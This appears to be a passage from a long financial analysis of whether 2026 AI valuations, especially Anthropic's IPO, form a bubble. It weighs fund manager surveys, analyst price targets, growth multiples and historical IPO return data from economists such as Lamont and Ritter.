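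The Nasdaq did fall more than 5% in October. Late that month, Graham and Janis (2026), in *Economist Dean Baker explains why AI Bubble is starting to POP!*, presented mounting debt and doubtful returns as signs that the boom was faltering. But stocks often fall 5% without then crashing, and the drop didn't stop Anthropic from listing. Burry's prediction has until about September 2027 to come true, a deadline that makes it easier to check than most bubble predictions.

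Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who took part in the conversation with Bernstein and Paul Krugman, gave two reasons to be careful about such calls. In April 2017 Furman called Tesla a bubble because investors valued it above Ford and General Motors, though it made fewer than 100,000 cars a year. Tesla's shares have since risen about 2,000%, turning $100 into $2,100, so even a 95% crash would leave the 2017 buyer with $105. The example shows that someone can be right that a price looks crazy and still make the wrong investment decision, though Tesla is unusually successful and plenty of other expensive shares have fallen and stayed down.

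Furman's other reason is that a small chance of an enormous payoff can justify a high price. Suppose Anthropic has a 5% chance of being worth $25 trillion and a 95% chance of being worth $300 billion. Its average value is then about $1.5 trillion, roughly what it listed at. That price would be fair even though a buyer would lose 80% of their money in 19 cases out of 20.

If investors are thinking this way, a crash would be weak evidence that they had overpaid, since they should mostly expect one. But the same reasoning can justify almost any price if people are free to pick the numbers. It also can't justify such prices for every AI company at once. If Anthropic takes over most of the economy, OpenAI and Google presumably don't, so investors who hold all three at these prices are counting some of the same winnings more than once.

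### Cheap models and customers who can leave

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own or rented computers. Bernstein and Cummings think such models could take much of the developers' business. They say that large companies such as AT&T are using more of these models, and that many firms have started cutting their AI spending.

Furman added that little keeps customers with one company. Google came to dominate search, but people can use Claude, ChatGPT or something else and get good results from any of them. He also thinks most people will need the newest model less and less, just as most drivers have no use for a car that goes 1,000 miles an hour.

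If Anthropic charges $10 for a task that an open model can do for $2, its customers have to believe that the better answer is worth another $8. As the open model improves, they believe this about fewer tasks, and Anthropic has to cut its price or lose the work on the rest.

So far, customers have mostly been willing to pay for more expensive models. Anthropic's revenue more than quadrupled during months when customers could have chosen cheaper ones, which is fairly strong evidence that open models haven't ruined the market yet. For difficult work, the extra cost is often small compared with the cost of staff. If a programmer costs $100 an hour, a model that saves ten more minutes is worth about $17 more. But cheap models may be good enough for programming too by 2031, so this growth is weak evidence about profits then.

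Open models also threaten some AI companies more than others. These models still need chips to run on, so a customer who leaves Anthropic may rent computing power from a hyperscaler such as Amazon or Microsoft to run one. Bernstein and Cummings still expect the hyperscalers to suffer, because the developers would rent less from them and their stakes in the developers would lose value. The damage would depend on how much computing power the departing customers keep using.

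### Demand that depends on the same boom

*The State of AI, 2026*, from the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, argues that a high fraction of Anthropic's and OpenAI's revenue comes from other AI companies, and that big clients can leave almost instantly because they pay by usage rather than by subscription. It calls much of this income "honeymoon revenue".

Suppose a start-up raises $100 from investors, pays Anthropic $60 to use Claude, and takes in $30 from its own customers. Anthropic's $60 of revenue is real, but the start-up can only pay that much while investors cover the difference. If they stop, it can pay Anthropic at most $30.

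Something similar happens between the largest companies, since cloud companies and Nvidia invest in AI developers and also supply them. Bernstein and Cummings note that if they left out the revenue companies get from firms they partly own, the hyperscalers would need even more revenue from other customers.

Suppliers in many industries finance their customers, so these circular payments don't show that demand is fake. Their importance depends on their size. If a tenth of Anthropic's revenue depended on start-ups that were about to run out of money, losing it would undo perhaps a month of growth at the pace of early summer. If half did, losing it would push revenue below its May level. Using this argument against a particular share price requires showing which case is closer, and a phrase like "a high fraction" is too vague to do that.

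### Sellers who choose when to sell

Owners of a private company usually know more about it than the public does, and they decide when to list. If they think a share is worth $80, they have a reason to sell when the public will pay $100, and they can wait when it will pay only $60. Buyers should therefore be suspicious when several companies go public while investors are very enthusiastic, and earlier waves of IPOs offer some support for that suspicion.

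In 2026, though, SpaceX sold only about 4% of itself to new investors, and Anthropic sold roughly 7%. People who were sure the price was far too high would want to sell more, although a very large sale might itself push the price down, and insiders often have to wait to sell.

AI developers also have an ordinary reason to sell shares: they need the money. Bernstein and Cummings point out that Google can pay for its AI research out of advertising, while Anthropic and OpenAI have no such business. Issuing new shares to buy computing power is quite different from a founder cashing out. Better evidence will come when the lock-ups end, the periods after an IPO when insiders may not sell. Heavy selling by people who don't need the cash would support the sceptics.

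### What fund managers feared and what they owned

Krugman, who described himself as "surprisingly uncertain" about whether AI is a bubble, looks for signs of popular mania. He remembers bars that showed financial news instead of sport in the late 1990s, and television programmes about flipping houses in the 2000s. He doesn't see much like that now. This is only weak evidence against a bubble, because professional investors can overpay even when the public isn't buying.

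Bank of America surveys fund managers every month. *In It to Win It* (Hartnett and Shelekhin, 2026) reports that 170 managers responsible for $461 billion answered its global questions in May. Two of the bank's measures appear in most of the year's coverage.

One measure is the share of fund managers who name an AI bubble as the biggest "tail risk", an unlikely event that would do a lot of damage. A manager can give that answer and still think AI shares are probably fine. The other is the "net overweight" in technology, which is the percentage of managers who hold more technology shares than their benchmark, minus the percentage who hold less. If 50 managers in 100 hold more and 13 hold less, the net overweight is 37%. 东方财富网's *美银全球基金经理调查：科技股净超配比例现2006年以来最大降幅* (2026) makes clear that this doesn't mean 37% of their money is in technology.

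| Month in 2026 | AI bubble named as biggest tail risk | Net overweight in technology |
|---|---|---|
| April | 5% | – |
| May | 11% | 33% |
| June | 28% | 26% |
| July | 45% | 18% |
| August | 32% | – |
| September | – | 30% |
| October | 23% | 37% |
| November | 34% | 12% |

The tail-risk figures for April to June come from Dew (2026), *AI bubble fears skyrocket for fund managers*. The July figure comes from Baxter (2026), *Revealed*, the August figure from Trustnet, and the October and November figures from Коммерсантъ's *Bank of America* (2026). The technology holdings figures for May and June come from 卜, *高处不胜寒？*, and the July figure from Webull's *Optimism on the Economy Is at a Record*. Those for September and October come from 金融界's *美银调查拉响“拥挤警报”* (2026), and the one for November from John (2026), *Investors slashed tech exposure allocations by most since 2006*.

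Bank of America has sometimes asked fund managers directly whether AI shares are in a bubble. In November 2025, 53% said they were, according to Bank of Scotland's *Fund managers remain bullish despite bubble fears and overvalued markets*. By July 2026 that had fallen to 43%, and 48% said they weren't. In October the question was different, and 45% expected an AI bubble in 2027 while 42% did not. Opinion was therefore split fairly evenly in 2026, and November's 34% is not the share of managers who believed in a bubble.

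The managers kept owning the shares. In every month with a figure, more of them were overweight in technology than underweight. In October, managers who expected a bubble slightly outnumbered those who didn't, yet the overweight was the highest since August 2020. These views and holdings are compatible, because someone who expects a bubble next year may want to own the shares while they rise, and a manager who avoids the best-performing shares for too long tends to lose clients.

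But managers did act on their fears. They cut their technology holdings in June and July as worry about a bubble grew, bought them back by October when the worry had eased, and then made their largest monthly cut since June 2006. Webull's July comment that nobody was selling the trade they feared most was already slightly overstated, and it was wrong by November.

Their view of spending changed even more. In August, 71% expected no hyperscaler to announce a cut in its investment that year. In November, 52% expected a cut within six months, and a record 38% thought companies were investing too much. The questions about cuts covered different periods, but that probably explains only part of the change. Bernstein and Cummings had complained in September that investors were dismissing their concerns, but by November many investors shared them.

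Even so, few managers were preparing for a disaster. Only 3% predicted a recession, and the managers held just 3.6% of their assets in cash, according to *Fund Managers Cut Their Tech Overweight by the Most Since 2006* (2026). Bank of America's strategists, who treat extreme answers partly as a signal to do the opposite, noted that the best times to buy technology had come after managers went underweight, which hadn't happened yet. The managers answered between 6 and 12 November, before anyone could trade Anthropic's shares, so their answers are about technology companies that were already on the market.

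## The case that the prices are justified

Most optimists accept that AI companies' prices look enormous compared with what the companies have earned so far. They argue that past earnings are a poor guide when sales double or triple within a year. For the prices to make sense, that growth has to last, business customers have to keep paying, and a few companies have to keep a good part of the profit. Some investors go further and expect AI to take over much of the work that companies now pay people to do.

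### What the investors who led the May round said

When Anthropic announced the round, Brad Gerstner, the founder of Altimeter Capital, credited Claude's latest advances with "large-scale adoption among the world's most demanding organizations". Marc Stad of Dragoneer thought both the technology and its commercial use were still in "the earliest days". Alfred Lin of Sequoia argued that Claude learns how businesses operate as they give it complicated work. If so, Claude will become harder to replace. Neil Mehta of Greenoaks stressed Anthropic's staff and culture.

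None of the four gave a forecast in the announcement, but Gerstner had said on a podcast in April that Anthropic could end 2026 with up to $100 billion of annualised revenue (Malik, 2026, *Altimeter’s Brad Gerstner Says Anthropic's Revenue Run Rate Could Triple In 2026*). That now looks a little high. Analysts' forecasts for the year imply an annualised pace of about $77 billion in the last quarter, though December alone could be well above that.

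Investors also had information that the public lacked. Anthropic expected second-quarter revenue of $10.9 billion, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Outlook Business' *Anthropic Surpasses OpenAI With $965 Bn Valuation After Latest Fundraise*. It took in about $11.6 billion, so anyone who relied on that forecast did not overestimate its revenue.

The four firms had each just invested more than $2 billion, so they gain if other people come to think Anthropic is worth more. They could still be right, and someone who risks $2 billion on an opinion probably believes it. Gerstner had also publicly pressed Altman on how OpenAI could afford about $1.4 trillion of computing commitments, so he has been willing to question AI spending. But a funding announcement includes only the views of investors who chose to invest.

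Amazon and Google have even more at stake. *Dario and Daniela Amodei ring the Nasdaq bell as Anthropic starts trading* (Dina, 2026) reports that they own nearly 15% and about 14% of Anthropic, respectively. They also sell it computing power, so their executives have a financial interest when they praise the demand for Claude.

### Why fast growth can justify a high multiple

Anthropic's valuation rose almost 16-fold between March 2025 and May 2026, from $61.5 billion to $965 billion. But in June, The Irish Times' *The AI bubble question* argued that the new price "no longer looks obviously excessive". The company's annualised revenue had grown from roughly $5 billion in September 2025 to $47 billion, so investors were paying about 20 times sales, compared with more than 90 times for SpaceX. Noah Smith, an American economist, called this relatively conservative for a company growing by about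 130% a quarter.

Two hypothetical companies illustrate the reasoning. Each has $50 of yearly revenue, keeps a quarter of its revenue as profit, and sells for $1,000, or 20 times revenue. The first never grows, so it earns $12.50 a year and its buyers have paid 80 times its yearly profit. The second triples its revenue in one year and doubles it in the next, to $300. It then earns $75 a year, so its buyers have paid about 13 times that profit.

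Tomasz Tunguz, a venture investor, applied this to real companies in the spring. Tunguz, in *Anthropic grew from $1B to $30B in 15 months*, compared each company's value with its expected revenue over the next 12 months:

| | Expected revenue growth | Value divided by next 12 months' revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 165% | 17 |
| Palantir | 62% | 49 |
| Cloudflare | 29% | 23 |

Tunguz thought that Anthropic's lower multiple was rational. The company needs a great deal of capital, nobody knows how profitable it will become, its growth is erratic, and governments might restrict what it can sell. Anthropic looks cheap next to Palantir, but Palantir may be too expensive, and Michael Burry was betting against it in September.

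One objection is that growth of 130% a quarter can't last, since it would multiply revenue by 28 in a year and would have taken Anthropic from $47 billion to $1.3 trillion. By the third quarter, growth had slowed to 47%, which is still enough to more than quadruple revenue in a year. The June argument therefore still holds, but with less room for error. The Irish Times had itself written that what mattered was how long growth could justify the price.

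In April, Axios' *Anthropic's unprecedented growth* (2026) described a search that found no company, in any industry or era, that had grown as quickly as Anthropic at its size without relying on acquisitions. Optimists take this as a sign of how exceptional Anthropic is, but it also means that no earlier case shows how such growth ends.

The other objection is that a revenue forecast can be right and the price still far too high, if little of that revenue becomes profit. In August, The Irish Times' *Talk of a $3tn Anthropic valuation shows how markets are changing* (2026) pointed out that people were discussing Anthropic's value entirely in terms of revenue. If competition and computing bills leave the second company in the example with a profit of 5% of revenue instead of 25%, it earns $15 a year and its buyers have paid 67 times that.

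The prices of companies that already make large profits are easier to defend. On 1 January, The Irish Times (2026) reprinted a Financial Times column that described the valuations of Meta and Alphabet, Google's parent company, at 25 to 30 times earnings, as optimistic but "not euphoric". The column didn't claim that AI would triumph, and said the market's current beliefs were more likely wrong than right. Anthropic has nothing like those earnings, so this defence doesn't apply to it.

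Even enthusiastic investors had only a rough idea of what Anthropic was worth. The valuation under discussion fell from $3 trillion in August to $2 trillion by the autumn, and to between $1.1 trillion and $1.5 trillion by mid-November, according to The Irish Times' *Why Anthropic’s IPO is nothing like Google’s* (2026). Eric Ries, who advises Anthropic on governance, had been uneasy since June. People he had once struggled to interest in Anthropic at a $5 billion valuation later begged to invest at up to $1 trillion. "I'm reflexively sceptical any time people are willing to pay any price," he said. His doubt carries some weight because an adviser to the company has more reason to talk its price up than down.

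### Why businesses that use AI to write code may keep paying

Programming is the optimists' best example because companies can compare the cost of a task with and without AI. The payments company Stripe gave Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to 1,370 engineers. Stripe used it to move 10,000 lines of code from one programming language to another in four days, a job estimated to take one engineer ten weeks, according to ICONIQ's *Tripling Down on Anthropic*. At $100 an hour, ten weeks of work costs $40,000. If one engineer supervised Claude for the four days, the labor cost $3,200 and Stripe saved almost $37,000 before paying for Claude.

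ICONIQ, an investment firm that co-led the May round, also reports that Ramp, a finance software company, cut the time it spends investigating technical failures by 80%. These results are impressive, but ICONIQ picked the examples and invests in Stripe, Ramp and Anthropic. It also labels the article "Written by Claude, edited by humans". A fairer test would include companies that tried Claude Code and stopped using it.

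Large savings give Stripe a reason to pay for an AI model, but not to stay with Anthropic if a rival's tool saves it as much and costs less. The optimists therefore have to assume that Claude will stay better than its rivals or that switching will be inconvenient.

The day after the funding announcement, Pauline Yang of Altimeter argued on CNBC that customers can swap one model for another but stay for the software around the model, including its connections to programs such as Salesforce that hold their data. As summarised in Podcast Digest's *CNBC Squawk on the Street with Pauline Yang* (2026), she cited net retention of over 500%, which means that for every $100 a group of customers paid a year earlier, the same group now pays more than $500, even after accounting for those who left.

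That is a very high figure, but net retention can be high even when most customers have left. If ten customers paid $10 each last year, and this year eight have left and the other two pay $300 each, net retention is 600%. Net retention is also highest while customers are still discovering what a product can do.

Customers seem to have room to spend more. Futurum Group's *Anthropic’s $65B Raise* cites the consultancy's own survey of 820 organisations, in which 78% expected to increase their AI budgets within a year and 63% were still spending a tenth or less of their technology budget on AI. Anthropic's sales are also fairly well spread, with 79% of third-quarter revenue coming from customers outside the top five, according to Sacra. But the other 21% came from just five customers, which are large enough that they can bargain hard.

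### Why a few companies might make large profits

Training a model costs about the same whether a thousand people use it or a billion. If a company spends $10 billion on training and $40 on running the model for every $100 of sales, it makes a profit of $2 billion on sales of $20 billion. If its sales double to $40 billion, its profit rises sevenfold, to $14 billion. A smaller competitor with the same training and running costs but only $5 billion of sales would lose $7 billion. This is why optimists expect the market to settle on a few large developers that earn a lot.

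The market already looks somewhat like that. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026), written for the research group Epoch AI, cites an estimate that the whole generative AI industry had annualised revenue of about $175 billion in June. Anthropic and OpenAI seem to take most of the revenue from the most advanced models. Other specialist model developers, such as France's Mistral and the Chinese labs, each had revenue below $1 billion a year at the latest count. Google isn't a specialist, but it sells leading models and can afford to undercut both companies for years.

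The profit calculation also assumes that the training bill stays at $10 billion. If keeping up with rivals means spending $24 billion on the next model, the company with $40 billion of sales makes no profit. This can happen even with only two or three suppliers, since each may feel it has to match the others. The optimists are right only if training costs grow more slowly than sales, and so far developers have kept spending more.

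Dean Baker, an economist who thinks AI is a bubble, doubts that the leading American companies will keep their share of the market. In July, his think tank's *AI Bubble Monitor* (CEPR, 2026) highlighted the rising use of Chinese models on OpenRouter, a service that lets developers choose among many models. Those developers can switch models more easily than most customers, and a cheap model can be widely used but bring in little revenue. The figures are still an early warning, because they show what customers do when switching is easy.

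### What faster AI progress would mean for revenue

The highest revenue forecasts measure the AI market against wages instead of software budgets. Needham, an American investment bank, thinks the AI market could reach 10% of a $56 trillion labour market, according to 中财网's *华尔街力挺AI黑马Anthropic 目标价150美元* (2026). That would be $5.6 trillion a year. If Anthropic took a tenth of it, its revenue would be $560 billion, more than ten times what analysts expect for 2026.

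Canaccord, another investment bank, explains how this might happen. At first, people ask an AI model questions and become a bit more productive. Later they give it whole tasks, which uses far more computing power and replaces work their company would otherwise have paid someone to do. Canaccord considers Claude Code early proof that customers will pay for this, according to 新浪财经's *Canaccord首次覆盖Anthropic给予“买入”评级* (2026).

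Whether revenue can keep growing this way depends on what is driving it. You and Bye distinguish between diffusion, in which more people adopt existing models, and progress, in which models gain new abilities. Diffusion slows after a few years as the market fills up, but each advance in the models can start a new wave of adoption, and the revenue pays for more computing power, which helps produce better models. On this view, sales jumped in early 2026 because programming tools became good enough to trust with real work, and further jumps may follow in other office jobs.

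You and Bye estimate how large the AI industry could become, without predicting that it will grow that much. Anthropic and OpenAI's combined annualised revenue grew from $30 billion to $105 billion in the first eight months of 2026. If it passes $300 billion within another year, You and Bye expect AI to become a trillion-dollar industry eventually, even if the models then stop improving. If the two companies' revenue kept tripling every year, it would match today's world economy in about six years. You and Bye call that calculation very naive, and use it to show that either growth slows a lot by the early 2030s or AI transforms the economy.

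They also give a more ordinary explanation, that programming tools may have produced a one-off jump in revenue, as ChatGPT did for OpenAI. OpenAI's revenue grew more than tenfold in 2023, after ChatGPT's release, and then only threefold in 2024. Growth already seems to have slowed during 2026, though the reported figures are too rough to confirm this.

Some investors in the May round had bet on fast progress well before it. One was Situational Awareness LP, a fund named after a 2024 essay in which its founder, Leopold Aschenbrenner, predicted very rapid advances in AI. Stad of Dragoneer called the technical progress "breathtaking" and thought it was making the future arrive sooner. These investors gain if others share their expectations, but such expectations are no longer unusual among AI researchers.

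It is less clear that very fast progress would be good for shareholders. If several companies can automate a job that costs $100,000 a year, competition may push the price down to $2,000, and the employer keeps most of the savings. Progress may also alarm governments and developers. In an essay published around the end of November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on companies to pace the development of new models, according to MarketWatch's *Anthropic's stock keeps rising* (2026). He also said Anthropic had put off the main training of its next model until January. Investors counting on new revenue from better models have to allow for such delays.

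### Analysts' price targets after the listing

At least 12 analysts rated Anthropic a buy on 1 December, three were neutral and none recommended selling, according to MarketWatch. The table compares the $83 offer price with six analyst price targets, which are estimates of what a share should be worth, usually in about a year.

| Firm | Target | Above the offer price | Main basis |
|---|---|---|---|
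| New Street | $105 | 27% | Revenue above $500 billion in 2030 |
| Wedbush | $120 | 45% | A vast market in office work, with adoption still early |
| Citizens | $125 | 51% | Revenue of $137 billion in 2027; all seven founders still in management |
| Canaccord | $135 | 63% | AI moving from software budgets to labour budgets |
| Needham | $150 | 81% | A tenth of the labour market; economies of scale and a premium brand |
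| Melius | $155 | 87% | Long-term earnings above $5 a share; operating margin above 30% |

New Street's figures come from *New Street empfiehlt Anthropic-Aktie mit Kursziel 105 Dollar* (Seyfferth, 2026), Citizens' from *Citizens Bank首次覆盖Anthropic 给予跑赢大盘评级及125美元目标价* (金融界, 2026), Melius's from 钛媒体's *Melius给予Anthropic“买入”评级，目标价155美元*, and Wedbush's from *Wall Street calls Anthropic ‘a steal’ and ‘generational opportunity’* (Chittum, 2026). Oppenheimer also started with a positive rating. Its target was apparently $150, above the Canaccord and Wedbush targets that Dina (2026) also mentions in *Anthropic falls below its $83 IPO price*.

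If Anthropic earns the $5 a share that Melius forecasts for 2030, someone who paid the $83 offer price and wants 10% a year needs the shares to reach about $122 by then, or 24 times earnings. That is quite ordinary for a growing company. Someone who pays Melius' target price of $155 in late 2027 needs about $206 by late 2030, or 41 times earnings. The forecast therefore supports the offer price much better than the target, unless earnings go well past $5.

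New Street's forecast requires revenue to grow by about 76% a year from 2026 to 2030. If Anthropic kept a quarter of the forecast $500 billion in revenue as profit and traded at 25 times that profit, it would be worth about $3.1 trillion, twice its value at the offer price. If it kept a tenth, it would be worth $1.25 trillion, and today's buyers would have lost money despite a nearly tenfold rise in sales.

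Citizens expects Anthropic's revenue to be $52.5 billion in 2026 and $137 billion in 2027, and a Goldman Sachs forecast that Chittum cites is almost the same. Anthropic took in about $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026, so these figures imply growth of only about 13% in the last quarter, followed by roughly 24% a quarter throughout 2027. Either the analysts expect growth to speed up again or, more likely, they have been cautious about the current quarter.

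The analysts also listed risks. Citizens named unintended behaviour by AI models and competition from Google, OpenAI and cheap open-weight models. Canaccord was concerned about the size of Anthropic's infrastructure commitments and how long its lead would last. Ygal Arounian of Wedbush didn't expect the model's delay to hurt revenue much, but said longer delays could. Sceptics cite largely the same risks, but the analysts consider them less likely or less damaging.

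Ken Mahoney, who runs an asset management firm, thinks they worry too little about the infrastructure. According to Chittum, Mahoney cited a Financial Times estimate that Anthropic would need more than $600 billion in annual revenue to earn an adequate return on its commitments. Even New Street's forecast for 2030 may fall short of that.

Scott Berg, an analyst at Needham, called the shares a "generational opportunity" in response to worries about their early fall. Facebook's shares fell 54% below their offer price within months of its 2012 listing, then recovered once the company learned to make money from mobile advertising. This is a good reason not to read too much into a bad first week, though Facebook, like Tesla, is an unusually successful example.

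According to Dina, the first analysts to publish worked for firms that hadn't helped sell the shares and so earned no fee from the offering. Those firms may still want a role in Anthropic's next share sale, and they earn money when clients trade. Analysts rarely recommend selling any company, so the absence of sell ratings means little. Analysts at the banks that ran the offering usually wait 25 days, in this case until mid-December, and their ratings will need more caution because their employers earned fees for selling the stock at $83.

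Price targets can also go out of date within weeks. By 1 December the shares were trading at around $110, above the $105 target of New Street, which had called them a buy two weeks earlier. Rob Oliver of the investment bank Baird, who started coverage that week, thought they could rise another 13%, which implies a target of about $124.

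## The case that AI can succeed while its shareholders lose

Some people accept most of what the optimists say about AI and still don't want the shares. Owen Lamont, a portfolio manager at Acadian Asset Management and a former finance professor, calls himself "a total AI optimist" but sees "absolutely no guarantee" that the companies going public this year will be the ones that profit. The investor Jeremy Grantham is gloomier. In *Valuing AI* (2026), he asks whether AI is an extreme bubble, a new golden era or both, and expects American share prices to fall back to their long-run trend either way.

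Lamont set out this position in July in the Goldman Sachs podcast *Is the Surge in US IPOs a Warning Sign for Investors?* (2026), which also features Jay Ritter. Ritter, an emeritus professor at the University of Florida who keeps detailed records of American IPOs since 1980, is less worried.

### Why share sales might reveal a bubble

Lamont thinks companies know better than outsiders what their shares are worth, and sell them when the price is too high. If a company has 100 shares, each really worth $10, and investors will pay $20, it can sell 10 new shares for $200. The company is then worth $1,200, or about $10.91 a share. The old shareholders have gained 91 cents a share at the expense of the new ones, who paid $20. If the market price were $5, selling new shares would cost the old shareholders money, and the company would do better to buy shares back.

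In *We are Not in an AI Bubble*, Lamont suspects that the whole market is too expensive when many companies sell shares at once, though one sale proves little. A wave of share sales is one of four signs he calls the "Four Horsemen of the Bubble Apocalypse". The others are prices that look too high by historical standards, investors who think prices are too high but will rise further, and a rush of new buyers. Around the end of 2025 he saw every sign except the share sales, though he was less sure about the prices. He concluded that AI was in a boom but not yet a bubble.

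His main measure is net issuance, the value of the shares companies sell in a year minus the value of those they buy back, as a percentage of the stock market's value. It passed 5% in 2000 and 2% in 2021, and share prices fell sharply after both. In November 2025 it was −0.9%, meaning companies were buying back more than they sold.

That record is impressive but short. Net issuance was also positive for much of the 1990s, and investors who avoided American shares for that reason missed a decade of excellent returns.

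### Whether a wave had formed by December 2026

In July Lamont said it hadn't. He wanted to see hundreds of IPOs a year, or about five a week, with very large first-day gains, and established companies selling shares too. He said one giant listing wasn't enough, because Saudi Aramco's in 2019 had meant nothing for the wider market.

The table compares 2026 with earlier years. The figures up to 2025 come from Ritter's *Initial Public Offerings* (2026), and the 2026 figures come from EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Widens Nasdaq’s 2026 Lead Over NYSE in U.S. Listings* (2026).

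| | IPOs | Money raised | Average first-day gain | IPOs that doubled on the first day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 476 | $65 billion | 71% | 115 |
| 2021 | 311 | $119 billion | 32% | 18 |
| 2025 | 90 | $39 billion | 29% | 5 |
| 2026, to about 20 November | 106 | $223 billion | – | – |

Measured by the number of IPOs, 2026 is still far from a wave. It has had a little over two a week, less than half of Lamont's threshold. The amount raised is a record, but most of it went to SpaceX and Anthropic. Worldwide, the amount raised in 2026 also rose, by 143%, while the number of listings fell by 13%, according to figures from the accounting firm EY reported by 东方财富网.

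Any such count depends on what qualifies as an IPO. The SEC's staff counted 374 in 2025, according to *Public & Private Offerings* (2026), while Ritter counted 90. Ritter leaves out shell companies, funds, banks and very cheap shares, among others. On the SEC's count, even a quiet year like 2025 would pass the "hundreds of IPOs" test, so Lamont restricts the test to companies with an operating business. The 2026 figures come from a different database and may not match Ritter's definition exactly, but the difference is unlikely to hide a wave of IPOs.

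First-day gains are harder to judge because there is no average yet for 2026. SpaceX rose about 19%, which is roughly what Lamont considers normal, and Anthropic's shares fell below their offer price soon after listing. But Lamont's remark that recent gains hadn't matched those of 2021 was a bit too reassuring. The 2025 average was only three percentage points lower than the 2021 average. Weighted by the money each IPO raised, it was higher, at 34% against 24% in 2021, though gains in both years were far below those of 1999.

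The biggest change is among established companies. Cisco, Microsoft and their peers were selling shares heavily before the 2000 crash, according to The Irish Times' *A $350bn Anthropic IPO doesn’t make this a bubble* (2025). But in November 2025, Acadian Asset Management's *Bubble Watch, Part 3* reports, only one of the five largest American companies was increasing its share count.

On 1 June 2026 Alphabet announced that it would sell $80 billion of shares to help pay for AI. Axios' *Alphabet seeks $80 billion to fund AI buildout* (2026) breaks this down into $30 billion that banks would sell at once, $10 billion for Warren Buffett's company Berkshire Hathaway, and $40 billion that Alphabet would sell gradually at market prices. Investors wanted more shares than the banks had to offer, so Alphabet increased the banks' part to about $35 billion and expected to raise about $85 billion in total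 (Alphabet (2026)). Cleary Gottlieb's *Alphabet in Upsized $90 Billion Equity Offerings* (2026) gives a higher total, probably because it includes the banks' option to take extra shares.

This sale is hard to reconcile with what Lamont told Goldman in July. He said that large companies were not selling shares, and that the "Magnificent Seven", very large technology companies including Alphabet, were all still buying theirs back. Ritter said in the same episode that some big technology companies had become net sellers, which fits Alphabet's announcement better.

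Still, Alphabet is only one company, and its plan is less than a tenth of the $1 trillion of new shares that Lamont had earlier suggested the seven might sell in a full AI bubble. In June the Financial Times reported that Meta, Microsoft and Amazon were planning similar sales, according to Advisorpedia's *A Massive Wave of New Stock Supply Is Headed for Markets*. If they all go ahead, this test will be much closer to being met.

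Across the whole market, buybacks still offset most or all of the new shares. In June Goldman expected the net supply of American shares to be roughly flat in 2026 (Altimetry). In 2021 net supply was 2% of the market's value. To match that in a market worth about $65 trillion, companies would have to sell $1.3 trillion more in shares than they bought back.

But Lamont's measure covers the whole stock market, and AI developers make up a small part of it. They also raised most of their money privately, and the measure doesn't count private fundraising. Anthropic's February and May rounds and OpenAI's March round came to $217 billion, including OpenAI's conditional money. That is almost as much as all American IPOs in 2026 had raised by late November. Lamont allowed that there might be an AI bubble in private markets. His test is therefore fairly good evidence that American shares in general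 weren't in a 1999-style bubble, but much weaker evidence about Anthropic or OpenAI.

Lamont had worries besides share sales. *The economist who said 'no bubble' just sounded the alarm* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that in early June he called the world stock market as wild as it had been in the dot-com years. The gap between winning and losing shares in April and May was about twice its usual size, and only two months, both around the 2000 peak, had shown a larger one. He was also worried by analysts' forecasts that the profits of large American companies would grow by 20.2% a year over the long term, a higher rate than analysts predicted at the 2000 peak. Since 1985 analysts have predicted 13% on average, while companies have delivered about 7%. Over five years, growth of 20.2% turns $100 of profit into about $251, while 7% turns it into $140. Investors who pay share prices based on 20.2%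 growth will probably lose money if profits grow by 7% a year, even though profits will have risen by 40%.

### Ritter's reply

Ritter agrees that heavy share sales tend to come before poor returns, but says that, like most such indicators, this one "works about 52% of the time". He was probably speaking loosely, and an indicator's value also depends on which movements it gets right. One that is wrong about small movements but right about crashes can be well worth following. There have been so few crashes that it's difficult to know whether heavy share sales are that kind of indicator.

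The two men disagree less than this suggests, because Lamont doesn't use the signal to time the market. He warned that a wave of IPOs can last for years, and said it is more likely to mark the start of a bubble than its end.

The returns for each year's IPOs in *Initial Public Offerings* (Ritter, 2025) support both of them. Shares of companies that listed in 1999 lost 48% on average over the three years after their first day of trading, those from 2000 lost 60%, and those from 2021 lost 49%. But 1996 was the busiest year on record, with 677 IPOs, and their shares gained 25% on average. Buyers would still have made far more in an index fund, because the market did 57 percentage points better.

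Ritter's more useful finding for a buyer of Anthropic or SpaceX is that companies with at least $100 million in annual sales when they listed have roughly matched the market afterwards, while smaller ones have done badly. The table uses Ritter (2026), in *Initial Public Offerings*, with sales in 2024 dollars and returns measured from the close of the first day's trading.

| IPOs from 1980 to 2023 | Number | First-day gain | Return over the next three years | Compared with the market |
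|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales below $100 million | 5,168 | 23% | 6% | −34 points |
| Sales of $100 million or more | 4,013 | 13% | 37% | −3 points |
| Sales of $1 billion or more | 835 | 10% | 32% | −2 points |
| Technology companies with sales of $100 million or more, without 1999 and 2000 | 963 | 20% | 53% | +14 points |

This is a good answer to the claim that new listings are generally bad investments. Anthropic and SpaceX passed $100 million in sales long ago, and losses before listing made little difference among companies of that size.

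It is a weaker answer to the claim that these particular shares are too expensive. The best result in the table leaves out 1999 and 2000, the years the pessimists have in mind. The averages also give a restaurant chain the same weight as SpaceX, and no company in the table listed at a valuation close to $1 trillion.

Ritter has also found that shares priced high relative to sales tend to do worse after an IPO, even at larger companies. Carson Group's *The Summer of Mega-IPOs* uses his data on companies with at least $100 million of sales. Those that traded at more than 40 times sales trailed the market by 58.5 percentage points over three years, while those below 5 times trailed by only 1.3. Schwab's *Are Initial Public Offerings (IPOs) Worth It?* (2026), an interview with Ritter, gives a gap of only 15.4% for companies above 40 times. The two figures for these companies differ so much that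 only the direction of the effect looks reliable, and neither source explains the difference.

SpaceX listed at about 95 times its 2025 revenue, which puts it clearly in Ritter's expensive group. Anthropic is a borderline case because its $1.5 trillion valuation was roughly 40 to 45 times its revenue over the previous 12 months, or a little less if that valuation includes shares it has promised but not issued. Its revenue is growing so fast that annualizing the latest quarter lowers the multiple to the low twenties. Most companies in the expensive group were probably much smaller than Anthropic, since only about a fifth of all companies that listed with at least $100 million of sales had reached $1 billion in sales. Anthropic's size may make it safer than those companies were, but its buyers have also paid in advance for a great deal of growth.

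Lamont advises waiting one to three years before buying any new listing, and Ritter's records give this some support. Newly listed companies have lagged others of the same size by only 0.3 percentage points in their first six months, then by 5.6 in the next six and 7.9 in the second year. The gap widens at about the time insiders usually become free to sell. Small companies dominate these averages too, so the pattern may not hold for a giant like Anthropic.

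### What happened to investors in railways and the internet

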